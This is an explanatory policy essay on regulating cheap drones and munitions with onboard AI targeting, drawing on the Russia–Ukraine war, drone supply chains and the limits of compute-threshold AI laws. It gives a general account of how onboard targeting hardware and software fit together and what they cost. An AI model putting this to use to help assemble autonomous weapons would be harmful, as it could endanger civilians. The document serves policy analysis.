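# Regulating Cheap Weapons with Onboard AI and the Small Firms That Make Them

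## What a cheap weapon with onboard AI is

A cheap weapon with onboard AI is a small drone or missile carrying a computer that runs a trained model to recognise objects in camera images. The weapon can use this to find or follow a target without a radio link to a pilot. The computers cost tens to hundreds of dollars, and students, hobbyists and robotics firms buy the same ones. Most of the public evidence about such weapons comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both armies use them.

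Armies want the computer mainly because of jamming. A pilot who flies a drone by radio loses control of it when the enemy jams the signal or when terrain blocks it as the drone descends. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports in *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy* that Ukrainian makers also have to assume satellite navigation will fail. Another reason is that both sides in the war are short of skilled people.

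Most AI law targets the few companies that train the largest general-purpose models, and most chip controls target data-centre hardware. Cheap weapons with onboard AI use small models and small computers. Whether other rules can cover them depends first on their components and what their software does.

### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a camera picture, into an output, such as the label "truck" and a position in the frame. During training, a computer works through thousands of example images, compares the model's outputs with the correct ones, and adjusts the numbers until errors become rare. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, the New York Times correspondent Andrew Kramer contrasts this with traditional software, for which a person writes the rules step by step. He writes that a trained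 system can handle situations nobody planned for, and that nobody can fully predict what it will do.

Running a trained model takes much less computing than training it. The model's numbers stay fixed, and the computer uses them to calculate an answer for each new picture. A weapon only has to run the model. The training can happen months earlier, on other machines in another country, and it produces a file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost. Embedded AI is a trained model that runs on a computer inside the device, without needing a network connection.

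The onboard computer can be very modest. In *Cloud to Edge*, Renney, Trad and colleagues (2026) tested language models, the kind of AI that writes text, on edge computers, the small low-power boards that run AI inside devices. They stored each of a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of the common 16, which shrinks a model of 1.5 billion numbers from about 3 gigabytes to about 0.75. An Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano kit, which cost them $305, produced about nine word-fragments a second from models of that size while drawing 12 to 13 watts. A single data-centre processor can draw 300 or more. A bare Raspberry Pi 5, at $223, managed only about 0.3 fragments a second. Models that detect vehicles in images are usually much smaller than these language models, so weaker boards can run them. The Ukrainian firm NORDA Dynamics runs its targeting software on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2, which is smaller and cheaper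 than the Pi 5.

The edge computer is one of several parts. The airframe is often crude. The Russian Molniya, discussed below, looks like a model aeroplane. A camera supplies the picture. A flight controller, a small circuit board also used in hobby drones, keeps the aircraft stable and turns steering commands into movements of the motors and control surfaces. The edge computer sits between the camera and the flight controller and runs the AI model. An integrator, a firm or workshop that assembles bought parts and software into a finished weapon, adds the warhead. All of these parts except the warhead have an ordinary civilian market.

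### Three degrees of autonomy

Remote piloting is the lowest degree of autonomy. A person watches the picture from the drone's camera and steers until impact, by radio or through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. The common first-person-view (FPV) drone works this way.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch of flight to a target a person has already chosen. For example, a pilot flies a drone within sight of a lorry and marks it. The software keeps the lorry in view and flies the drone into it, even if the lorry moves or the link to the pilot breaks. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes the underlying technique, machine vision, as image recognition that stores a picture of the target and locks on to it. Soldiers and journalists often call this stage the "last mile".

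At the highest degree of autonomy is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People still decide whether to launch it, where to send it and what kinds of object the model should look for, but not which particular object it strikes.

These degrees of autonomy differ in who or what selects the object the weapon hits. Whether the weapon has a radio link is a poor guide to this. A drone under terminal guidance may fly its last few hundred metres without a link, but it is still attacking something a person picked. A munition that flies to preset coordinates also has no link, and it selects nothing. An autonomous weapon could carry a working radio that nobody uses to approve the strike.

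### Mines, radar-seekers and "AI-LAWS"

Weapons that strike without a human decision at the last moment are much older than machine learning. A naval mine explodes when a ship sets off its trigger, and a heat-seeking missile follows a hot engine. Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find something to attack. One of them, the Israeli Harpy, has been in service since the late 1980s and dives on radar transmitters. In submissions to the United Nations, the United States has defined lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as those that identify, select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Critics say this definition could also cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

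*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate category, "AI-LAWS", for weapons that meet two criteria. First, the weapon cannot function without machine-learning methods, which bring their own risks: mistaking one object for another, escalating unpredictably, or performing badly in surroundings unlike the training data. Second, at least one capability that depends on AI contributes to targeting or the use of lethal force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person supervises. The Harpy fails the first criterion. Its tracking function is simple, so its behaviour is predictable, and earlier rules already cover it. A weapon that relies on a neural network may not behave as predictably. The paper gives the example of a targeting model that was trained on data from forests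 and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

The two definitions cover different weapons. A mine may count as an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not an AI-LAWS. An FPV drone with terminal guidance falls outside the American definition because a person picks its target, but it is probably an AI-LAWS because it depends on a trained model to apply force. Guidance software can change what a weapon strikes even after a person has chosen the target. The Institute for the Study of War describes a video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle that a person had chosen, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. This weakens the objection that a tracker which only follows what the pilot has marked contributes nothing to the decision to use force, and so fails the second criterion, which covers contributing to decisions or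 advising on them.

A regulator who adopts the broader category would therefore cover far more than "killer robots", including guidance modules that Ukraine already receives in the tens of thousands.

### Prices and volumes

The cheapest well-documented module is the TFL-1, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which takes over an FPV drone for the final 400 to 500 metres. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, drawing on a late 2025 report in Le Monde, puts its price at $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the cost of a typical FPV drone. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives about $450 for a complete drone with the module built in, roughly 10% more than without it, which implies an extra cost of only about $40. These figures don't quite match, perhaps because manufacturers pay less for the module than brigades do, or because the two publications describe different drones.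 By either account, the module adds little to the price of an already cheap weapon.

The Skynode, a miniature computer that the US-German firm Auterion sells with its own software, a camera and a radio, is at the upper end of the price range. Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones* reports that Auterion agreed to deliver 33,000 of them to Ukraine by the end of 2025, under a Pentagon contract ten times larger than the previous one. The contract was reportedly worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 a module. That is 15 to 30 times the price of a TFL-1, though the Skynode package contains more and can track moving targets up to a kilometre away. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* gives a price of $6,000 for the Hornet, a complete weapon with a longer range. The Hornet is a polystyrene aircraft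 with a two-metre wingspan and a range of more than 100 kilometres, which Ukrainian units were flying against Russian supply routes in the spring of 2026.

The cheap modules' performance is less certain than their price. Velhan reports that all of the first ten TFL-1 launches in one unit's trials hit their targets, and that the unit ordered 30 more. The Nemesis brigade bought 100, and one of its pilots said that about half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded. Both samples are tiny, and the second figure is hard to interpret without a success rate for ordinary drones in the same conditions. A Ukrainian soldier with the callsign Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that a gust near the ground can carry a drone off course and that the algorithm cannot decide to make a second pass. He had not seen such systems in wide practical use. Velhan, however, reports that the Defence Ministry had certified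 the TFL-1 and that around 20 brigades had it.

### From "not here yet" to Zaporizhzhia

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale, and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. There was good evidence for this. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". Cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and homing on moving targets was unreliable. Both armies had meanwhile turned to fibre-optic drones, which are immune to jamming and need no advanced software. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from another Washington research centre, had likewise found that AI improved single functions such as tracking and navigation but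 did not make whole systems autonomous.

The Institute recorded an exception, a Russian drone that a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist described in May 2025. According to the specialist, the drone carried a Jetson module, navigated by visual landmarks, classified and selected its own targets, and could strike without human authorisation. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six.

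The middle degree of autonomy spread over the rest of that year. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a January summary of New York Times reporting, describes the growing frontline use of drones that complete the last stage of an attack by themselves. Ukrainian officials date the first tests in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, to May 2026. On 3 July, Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported in the Kyiv Post that Russia had begun "mass-deploying" an autonomous version of the Molniya there. The article included a picture from the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov.

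Three days later a Molniya killed three people near a petrol station in the city: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. According to the Ukrainian investigators and officers whom Kramer interviewed, Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. When it got close, the onboard computer was to choose the exact point of attack, most likely the propane tanks, which its model had been trained to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to steer round a building beside the station and exploded before reaching its target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system had killed civilians.

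Much of this account comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them, and Ukraine is a party to the war. New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones from the tests and photographed a computer in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were Jetson Orins, which it says it does not sell in Russia but which resellers offer widely. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out. Only Ukrainian testimony supports the claim that this drone flew in a group of about six, none of them transmitting. The Ukrainian sources also say that investigators could read its computer's memory because it was unencrypted, and that they found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object it was to attack.

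The Nvidia module, which Bondar told Kramer "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI, does not prove them on its own, because the same board can run a tracker for targets that a pilot has marked. The missing antennas rule out a pilot who steers or approves by radio, but not a drone that flies by landmarks to a fixed spot. Only the code would show whether the drone does that or picks its own target, and no outsider has described the code at first hand.

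If the account is right, part of the Institute's reasoning is out of date. The Institute had assumed that drones able to select targets would need significant computing power and a large data cloud. That may be true of training, and of a drone that has to tell friend from foe along a whole front. But a drone that looks for propane tanks in one city needs only a short list of objects and a computer worth a few hundred dollars. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the system had learned to track its objects in virtual reality, so even the training may not have required much footage from the field. The Institute had expected that the two armies might begin with narrow tasks like this. Its conclusion about scale is harder to overturn, because "mass" deployment is the Kyiv Post's term and none of these accounts gives a count of the autonomous drones Russia has launched at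 Zaporizhzhia.

*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports an interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had just dismissed as Ukraine's defence minister. Fedorov said Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets with no radio link and had used it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, but had not put it into mass production.

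### The same hardware on both sides of the line

An FPV drone with a camera and an onboard computer can run different kinds of targeting software. One kind waits for the pilot to mark an object and then follows it, which is called terminal guidance. Another searches the camera image for anything that matches a list and attacks the first match, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. An inspector with both drones on a bench might see no difference between them.

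Makers already work on both sides of this line. The Fourth Law sells the TFL-1 as terminal guidance, but its head, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, that the company was also testing drones that take off, identify targets and pursue them autonomously. The TFL-1 has a manual mode, an AI targeting mode and a neural-network mode for armoured vehicles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write more generally that a single loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks depending on its mission.

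The starkest example is also the least certain. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said in June 2026 that ten quadcopters sent to the front two years earlier in "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers without a human taking part in the final decision. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* takes the story from an interview in New Scientist. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls confirmation unlikely because Ukraine's official position is that it fields no such systems. If the test happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, only a setting separated the two kinds of weapon. The Small Wars Journal article adds that armies buy and regulate equipment as though its abilities were fixed, although a software update a week after delivery can greatly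 extend what a drone can do.

The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia also shows that it can be hard to say what counts as "the target". Its operators chose a petrol station. If the station was the target, a person picked it and the software only steered the last stretch, much as terminal guidance does. If the target was a particular tank within the station, the machine selected it. Kramer and the Ukrainian investigators take the second view, which seems the better one, since no person had seen or marked the object that the drone was to hit. But the answer depends on how large an area an operator may name and still claim to have chosen a target, and a maker trying to stay within a rule could describe the same weapon either way.

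Investigators could argue about this only because they could read the computer's memory. If the module had been encrypted, they would have had only an airframe, a camera and a Jetson, with no antenna, which is consistent with either kind of weapon.

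## Who makes these weapons and whom a rule could bind

Weapons laws usually place duties on "the manufacturer", but a drone with onboard AI rarely has just one. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* describes a typical case. Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest drone makers, builds the airframe and fits it with The Fourth Law's TFL-1 guidance module. Other companies designed the chips on both firms' circuit boards, and soldiers may modify the drone again in a workshop near the front. If the drone hits the wrong lorry, the work of several makers will have contributed to the mistake.

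A regulator can bind a maker only if the maker is a legal person whom a court can fine, keeps records that an inspector can read, and has something to lose, such as a licence or a place on an approved list. A customer large enough to set terms can do part of the regulator's work. None of this helps if the maker answers only to a government that wants the weapons.

### Chips and boards

Few companies design the chips. Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a study of Ukrainian drone parts, names seven leading designers of satellite-navigation chips (u-blox in Switzerland, three American companies, two Chinese and one Taiwanese) and five of motion sensors. The best-known edge computers come from Nvidia in California and Raspberry Pi in Britain. Both companies are publicly traded, have audited accounts and must obey export law, so they have something to lose if they break a government's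 rules. Neither has a customer in the weapons trade big enough to dictate terms.

The tightest bottleneck in the supply chain is the AT7456E, a chip that overlays speed, altitude and battery level on the pilot's video feed. Only Chinese factories make it, and the Institute found no other affordable option for FPV drones. Even so, it would be a poor focus for a rule about autonomy, because a drone that picks its own target has no pilot who needs the overlay. Edge computers matter more to autonomy, but they have substitutes. The Orange Pi, for example, is a cheap alternative to the Raspberry Pi, and Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues, who interviewed Ukrainian parts makers in late 2025, list it among the parts in Ukrainian jamming equipment.

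Board makers, who solder chips onto circuit boards, are more numerous. Savchii and colleagues name seven Ukrainian makers of flight controllers and related electronics, and estimate that Ukrainian products fill only about a quarter of that market. These are registered companies that pay tax, but most have no contract with the state. They sell to an integrator, which signs the defence contract, is solely responsible for it, and need not name its suppliers.

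Ukrainian drone makers import many of their parts from China. In the Snake Island Institute survey, 29 of 30 Ukrainian manufacturers imported something from there. China's share of the value of imported drone parts fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025, and suppliers in the European Union gained most of the share China lost. These figures leave out parts made in Ukraine. Savchii and colleagues estimate, from manufacturers' own reports, that Ukrainian firms supply 85% of airframes but only 14% of thermal cameras and 12% of motors, and the Ukrainian motors contain Chinese magnets.

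RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine advances drone production without Chinese components* (2026), summarising the New York Times in March, says that Ukraine can now build drones with no Chinese parts. Three months later, industry representatives in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026) put the Chinese share of components as high as 40% at some companies. Both can be true because Chinese parts are still cheaper. A Chinese power transistor for a motor controller costs 20 to 30 cents in bulk, while a Western one can cost $1 to $1.50.

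Russia, too, depends on Chinese chips, motors, magnets and batteries, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute IFRI. The Chinese government is therefore best placed to put pressure on both armies' suppliers, and it already restricts exports of drone parts.

### Guidance software

Nobody has a good count of the firms that write guidance software. KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, left AI out of its March 2026 market figures because armies buy it as part of other products. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets. It also counts 46 AI products on Brave1 Market, the state's online shop for defence technology. These figures suggest that dozens of firms write such software, rather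 than hundreds.

CSIS describes their product as a standalone module that fits anything from a small FPV drone to a gun turret on a ground robot. But KSE Institute reports that software written for one camera or computer often needs re-integration to run with another maker's parts, and Kostiuk and colleagues add that soldiers cannot swap modules between airframes in the field. This helps a regulator, because a software firm that has to work with each integrator will know who its customers are.

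Kyiv could also attach conditions to two things the firms want: a place in the state's shop and combat footage to train their models. The Kyiv Independent reports that the state supplies such footage through a platform called Brave1 Dataroom. A firm could avoid the conditions on footage if a model can learn in virtual reality, as Kushnikov said of the Russian system at Zaporizhzhia. For now, the Ukrainian government's plan for regulating AI leaves defence out, according to KSE Institute, partly because the battlefield changes too fast.

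### Hundreds of integrators

Estimates of the number of Ukrainian drone makers differ widely. KSE Institute found at least 150 companies active in 2025. The Snake Island Institute estimated 7 in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024, and Savchii and colleagues report more than 900 makers of unmanned systems of all types. Counts that include other kinds of firms are higher. The Snake Island Institute (2026) counted about 1,500 defence-technology companies in 2025, and Kostiuk and colleagues report more than 2,000 start-ups and small firms that deal with the state agency Brave1. The most relevant figure for a rule on onboard AI is the defence ministry's count of more than 200 companies that produce drones with AI, though the ministry has an interest in showing a large industry.

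Company registrations give an idea of how fast the field changes. *Game of drones*, published in October 2025 by the Warsaw research centre OSW, counts 41 new aerospace firms in Ukraine in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. Another 107 registered in the first four months of 2025, so a regulator who had a full list of makers at the start of that year would have had to add almost one name a day.

Output has grown with the number of firms. KSE Institute values Ukrainian drone production in 2025 at $6.3 billion, more than double the year before. OSW puts output at about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and expected more than 4.5 million in 2025. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reported in August that makers were producing about 300 long-range drones a day.

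However, KSE Institute finds that a few large producers earn much of the revenue, and a handful of models dominate the market for heavy bomber drones. When the defence ministry opened a platform in June 2025 for brigades to order FPV drones directly, it admitted only about a dozen manufacturers. The state is also a powerful customer. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that it can afford only about a third of what Ukrainian arms makers could produce, so a firm that loses state orders may not find another buyer.

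So a rule written into state contracts could cover most of the drones while missing most of the makers. If the aim is to make the average drone more reliable, the big firms matter most. But a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would also have to reach small workshops, because one workshop can break it with a handful of drones; Kokhanovskyy's account of "Terminator mode" involved ten.

### A firm of ten people

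Full-time paperwork for one employee takes up a tenth of the workforce at a firm of ten, but only a thousandth at a firm of a thousand. Many Ukrainian start-ups also lack proper accounts, according to KSE Institute, so they would need to set up basic bookkeeping before they could meet a duty to keep sales records.

Delays may hurt small firms more than wage costs do. In December 2024 Ukraine began to require a certificate of technical compliance and an expert assessment before the military could buy a drone model. The aim was reasonable, since Ukraine's drone forces were flying more than 250 models of uneven quality, some from home workshops funded by volunteers. But OSW found that the rule slowed purchases and created a new opportunity for corruption, because sales now depended on paperwork. Each model must go through this process however many units the firm sells, so the burden is greatest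 for small firms that keep changing their designs, as the army wants them to.

Some firms may never hear of a rule, such as a new reporting duty. Savchii and colleagues found parts makers who did not even know about a state grant programme that would have helped them buy equipment.

According to UNITED24 Media, an association of Ukrainian drone makers has warned that companies may keep moving production to Poland, Lithuania or the Czech Republic unless the state makes its purchasing predictable and its export rules clear. The association is a lobby, and its warning concerns sales more than regulation.

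Exempting small firms, as many business regulations do, would leave a large part of this trade outside the rule. An integrator could also avoid the rule by splitting itself into several small companies.

### Makers outside company law

Some makers are military units rather than companies. Ukrainian brigades build and modify drones for their own use, and KSE Institute calls this production "statistically invisible" because nobody sells anything. Savchii and colleagues interviewed people from five military workshops. Much of the workshops' work is replacing radio parts that became outdated between order and delivery, and Ukrainian rules let units buy components directly. Workshops have no licence that a regulator could revoke, but their commanding officers can order them to follow a rule, which can work faster than a fine. However, the defence ministry wants AI on every drone at the front,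 so it has little reason to give such an order. Inspecting only factories would also miss any changes that workshops make later.

Armed groups have no commanding officer who answers to a state. The best-known case is the Islamic State. In 2016 and 2017, its workshops in Iraq and Syria rigged shop-bought quadcopters to drop small munitions. A pilot flew each one, and none carried targeting AI. The group bought drones and parts abroad, partly through front companies, so a regulator could have bound only the sellers.

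Only the Russian government could directly regulate Russia's drone industry. One of the industry's main centres, the Alabuga special economic zone, makes copies of the Iranian Shahed attack drone and has the address, accounts and state customer that a regulator would need. Foreign governments can reach only the suppliers. The Snake Island Institute cites reports that 97 Chinese suppliers sent at least $67 million worth of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone producers in 2023 and 2024.

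Even that link may be weakening. The founder of the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones says he was negotiating for a Chinese factory's whole output, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russian buyers bought the factory. The head of Vyriy says a Russian customer similarly bought production lines to move them to Russia. Both men compete with the Russians for parts, so they may be exaggerating. But if production does move to Russia, there will be no foreign seller of those parts to regulate.

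### Where few firms stand

An inspector who spent one week on each company would need less than two months to cover the seven designers of navigation chips, but more than 17 years to cover the 900 companies that Savchii and colleagues counted. Any rule that requires compliance checks therefore takes far less work to enforce at the top of the supply chain than among integrators.

The main objection is that the companies at the top sell mostly to civilians. The Snake Island Institute puts the number of u-blox navigation modules deployed in 2024 at about a billion. If each of the 4.5 million drones that OSW expected Ukraine to build in 2025 had carried one, they would have used less than half of one per cent of that number. A form required of every buyer would burden more than 200 lawful customers for each drone. Edge computers sell in smaller numbers, but a form would also burden the students,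 hobbyists and robotics firms that buy them.

This is a strong argument against putting duties on buyers. It is weaker against duties on the designer, such as keeping sales records or answering an investigator's questions about a serial number, which a lawful customer might never notice. But a designer often doesn't know who the final customer is, as with the Jetsons in Russian drones. Resellers stand between the designer and the workshop, and there are many of them. By mid-2025, 67 suppliers had shipped satellite-navigation receivers to Ukraine alone. Customer checks would have to happen at the reseller level, where a rule would have to bind more firms.

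The objection mostly doesn't apply to guidance-software firms. There are probably only dozens of them in Ukraine, and they know their integrators. A rule aimed at them would affect few lawful buyers outside the arms trade, because hardly any civilian needs software that steers a drone into a lorry. The weakness of such a rule is that an employee or a customer can copy the software in seconds and run it on a computer from any electronics shop.

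## Why rules for frontier AI developers miss these weapons

A firm that writes guidance software usually trains AI models, but the main AI laws apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the largest models. Most of these laws identify a frontier developer by a training compute threshold, which means they cover a model or its developer when training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

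### What triggers each rule

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, consolidated text). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

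In either case, the model must be general-purpose. The Act's definition, which the European Commission quotes in its guidance, requires "significant generality" and the ability to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A model that marks lorries in a video frame performs only one task.

The Act also does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. This exclusion covers both ministries and private companies.

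California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many different tasks. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The definition excludes "lawful activity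 of the federal government".

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same tests as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's 10^26 operations, its $500 million and its exception for the federal government. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also defines a "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental body, so an army that trained its own model would not be a developer under the law.

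On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that sets no numerical threshold for the models it covers. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before they release a model. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies are to run classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency makes the decision, and that developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.

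A test of hacking ability would not pick out a model that detects lorries. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished the framework in August but has not published it, so outsiders cannot check whether it has other criteria. They also don't know which models it covers, as *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) says.

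### How far below the line a detector falls

The following figures are an illustration and do not describe any particular weapon. A small object detector needs about 10^10 operations to process one image. Adjusting the model's numbers during training roughly triples the work, to 3 × 10^10. Suppose a firm has 100,000 images and runs through the whole set 100 times. That makes ten million image passes, and the total is

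10^7 × 3 × 10^10 = 3 × 10^17 operations.

The American threshold of 10^26 is about 300 million times higher, and the European one about 30 million times higher. Even if the model were a hundred times larger and the firm trained it for a hundred times as many passes, the total would be 3 × 10^21, less than 1/30,000 of the American threshold.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at 2 × 10^21 operations and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25. Training the detector in the illustration takes less than a six-thousandth as many operations as training GPT-2. One graphics card sustaining 10^13 operations a second would train it in a little over eight hours.

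Lowering the threshold is therefore impractical, because one low enough to catch this detector would also catch GPT-2 and many student projects. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, found a milder version of the same problem. Puri estimated how much computing a criminal or propagandist would need for disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns, and compared it with five ordinary workloads, including protein research, spam detection and object recognition for self-driving vehicles. Each ordinary workload needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. Puri did not study weapons, but a drone recognising a lorry does so nearly the same job as a self-driving car recognising one that counting operations could not distinguish the two.

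### The case against compute as a measure of danger

The fullest argument that computing power is the wrong measure for weapons comes from Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*. The two Berkeley researchers use "mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing went into it. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules that limit AI for the sake of national security should pick out the systems that people can use as weapons.
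2. A system's usefulness as a weapon depends on its data and algorithms as well as its computing power, and on who uses it and for what.
3. A narrow system with the right data can have a serious military effect with very little computing.
4. A very large model may have no plausible use as a weapon.
5. A compute threshold therefore lets dangerous systems through and catches harmless ones, so it cannot replace a definition of what the rules are meant to prevent.

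The argument depends mostly on the third premise, for which Gupta and Reddie give two examples. The first is Ukraine's army, which runs models on Jetson Orin boards that are roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200 data-centre processor. These models have millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest language models. The second is Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin for training a detector to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

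The Ukrainian example is the better one because it involves weapons in use, although the first results from individual brigades were mixed. The Zhousidun data set shows that somebody wanted such a detector, but it doesn't prove that the detector works from a moving missile in bad weather. Gupta and Reddie also cite DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large, strong Chinese models trained on chips that complied with American export rules. Those are large general-purpose models, so they are evidence about chip controls but not about weapons that use narrow AI.

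Gupta and Reddie also argue that because the US government never defined the weapons use it wanted to prevent, officials could trade its thresholds for other concessions. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a worldwide framework for chips and trained models. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. On their account, none of these decisions required anyone to show that a particular military danger had grown or shrunk.

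One proposal would define weaponised AI by its effects rather than by compute. An AI system would count as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. Government-backed laboratories would test for that capability, for example by measuring how well a model recognises targets when its sensors are degraded. A crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find military targets would not count.

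This approach works less well for cheap weapons than the crop example suggests. A traffic-camera model that recognises lorries needs no retraining to recognise an army's lorries. The regulator must either treat that model as a weapon from the start, along with much ordinary software, or rely on intent, which Gupta and Reddie call difficult to prove. The tests would also depend on makers handing over their models. An American laboratory could require this of a firm seeking an American export licence, but could hardly require it of a workshop behind the front in Donetsk.

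### The reply from defenders of thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. Belfield agrees that regulating a model by its capabilities would be more direct. But developers often discover those capabilities only after training, or even after release, whereas they can count operations in advance. Compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose 2024 paper is a standard reference on these thresholds, for both points.

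On this view, a threshold is a first filter that selects which general-purpose models to evaluate for danger. That is useful for a model that can do thousands of things, some of which surprise its developer, but of little use for a lorry detector, whose maker already knows what it is for.

The narrow reach is also deliberate. Belfield wants regulators to concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and writes that frontier AI is only part of the field. California's legislators likewise said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They did find that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but that finding too is limited to foundation models.

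Casper and colleagues also answer the objection that thresholds catch harmless models. They argue that if a rule only requires registration or reporting, a company covered by mistake just has to do some paperwork. That is a fair point about a company that can afford to train at 10^26 operations, but it doesn't apply to a much lower threshold, which would put the same paperwork on drone firms with ten employees.

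The reply works as a defence of the laws in California, New York and the European Union, which were not written to control drones, but it is also an admission that those laws do not cover these weapons. Gupta and Reddie's criticism is stronger where a government has justified limits on computing by citing a foreign military, as the United States did when it restricted chip exports to China in 2022.

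### Large models behind small ones

A frontier model can help somebody build a drone without running on it. It might write the drone's software, train the smaller model that runs onboard, or supply a starting point for that model, so rules on the frontier model's developer could in principle affect the weapon.

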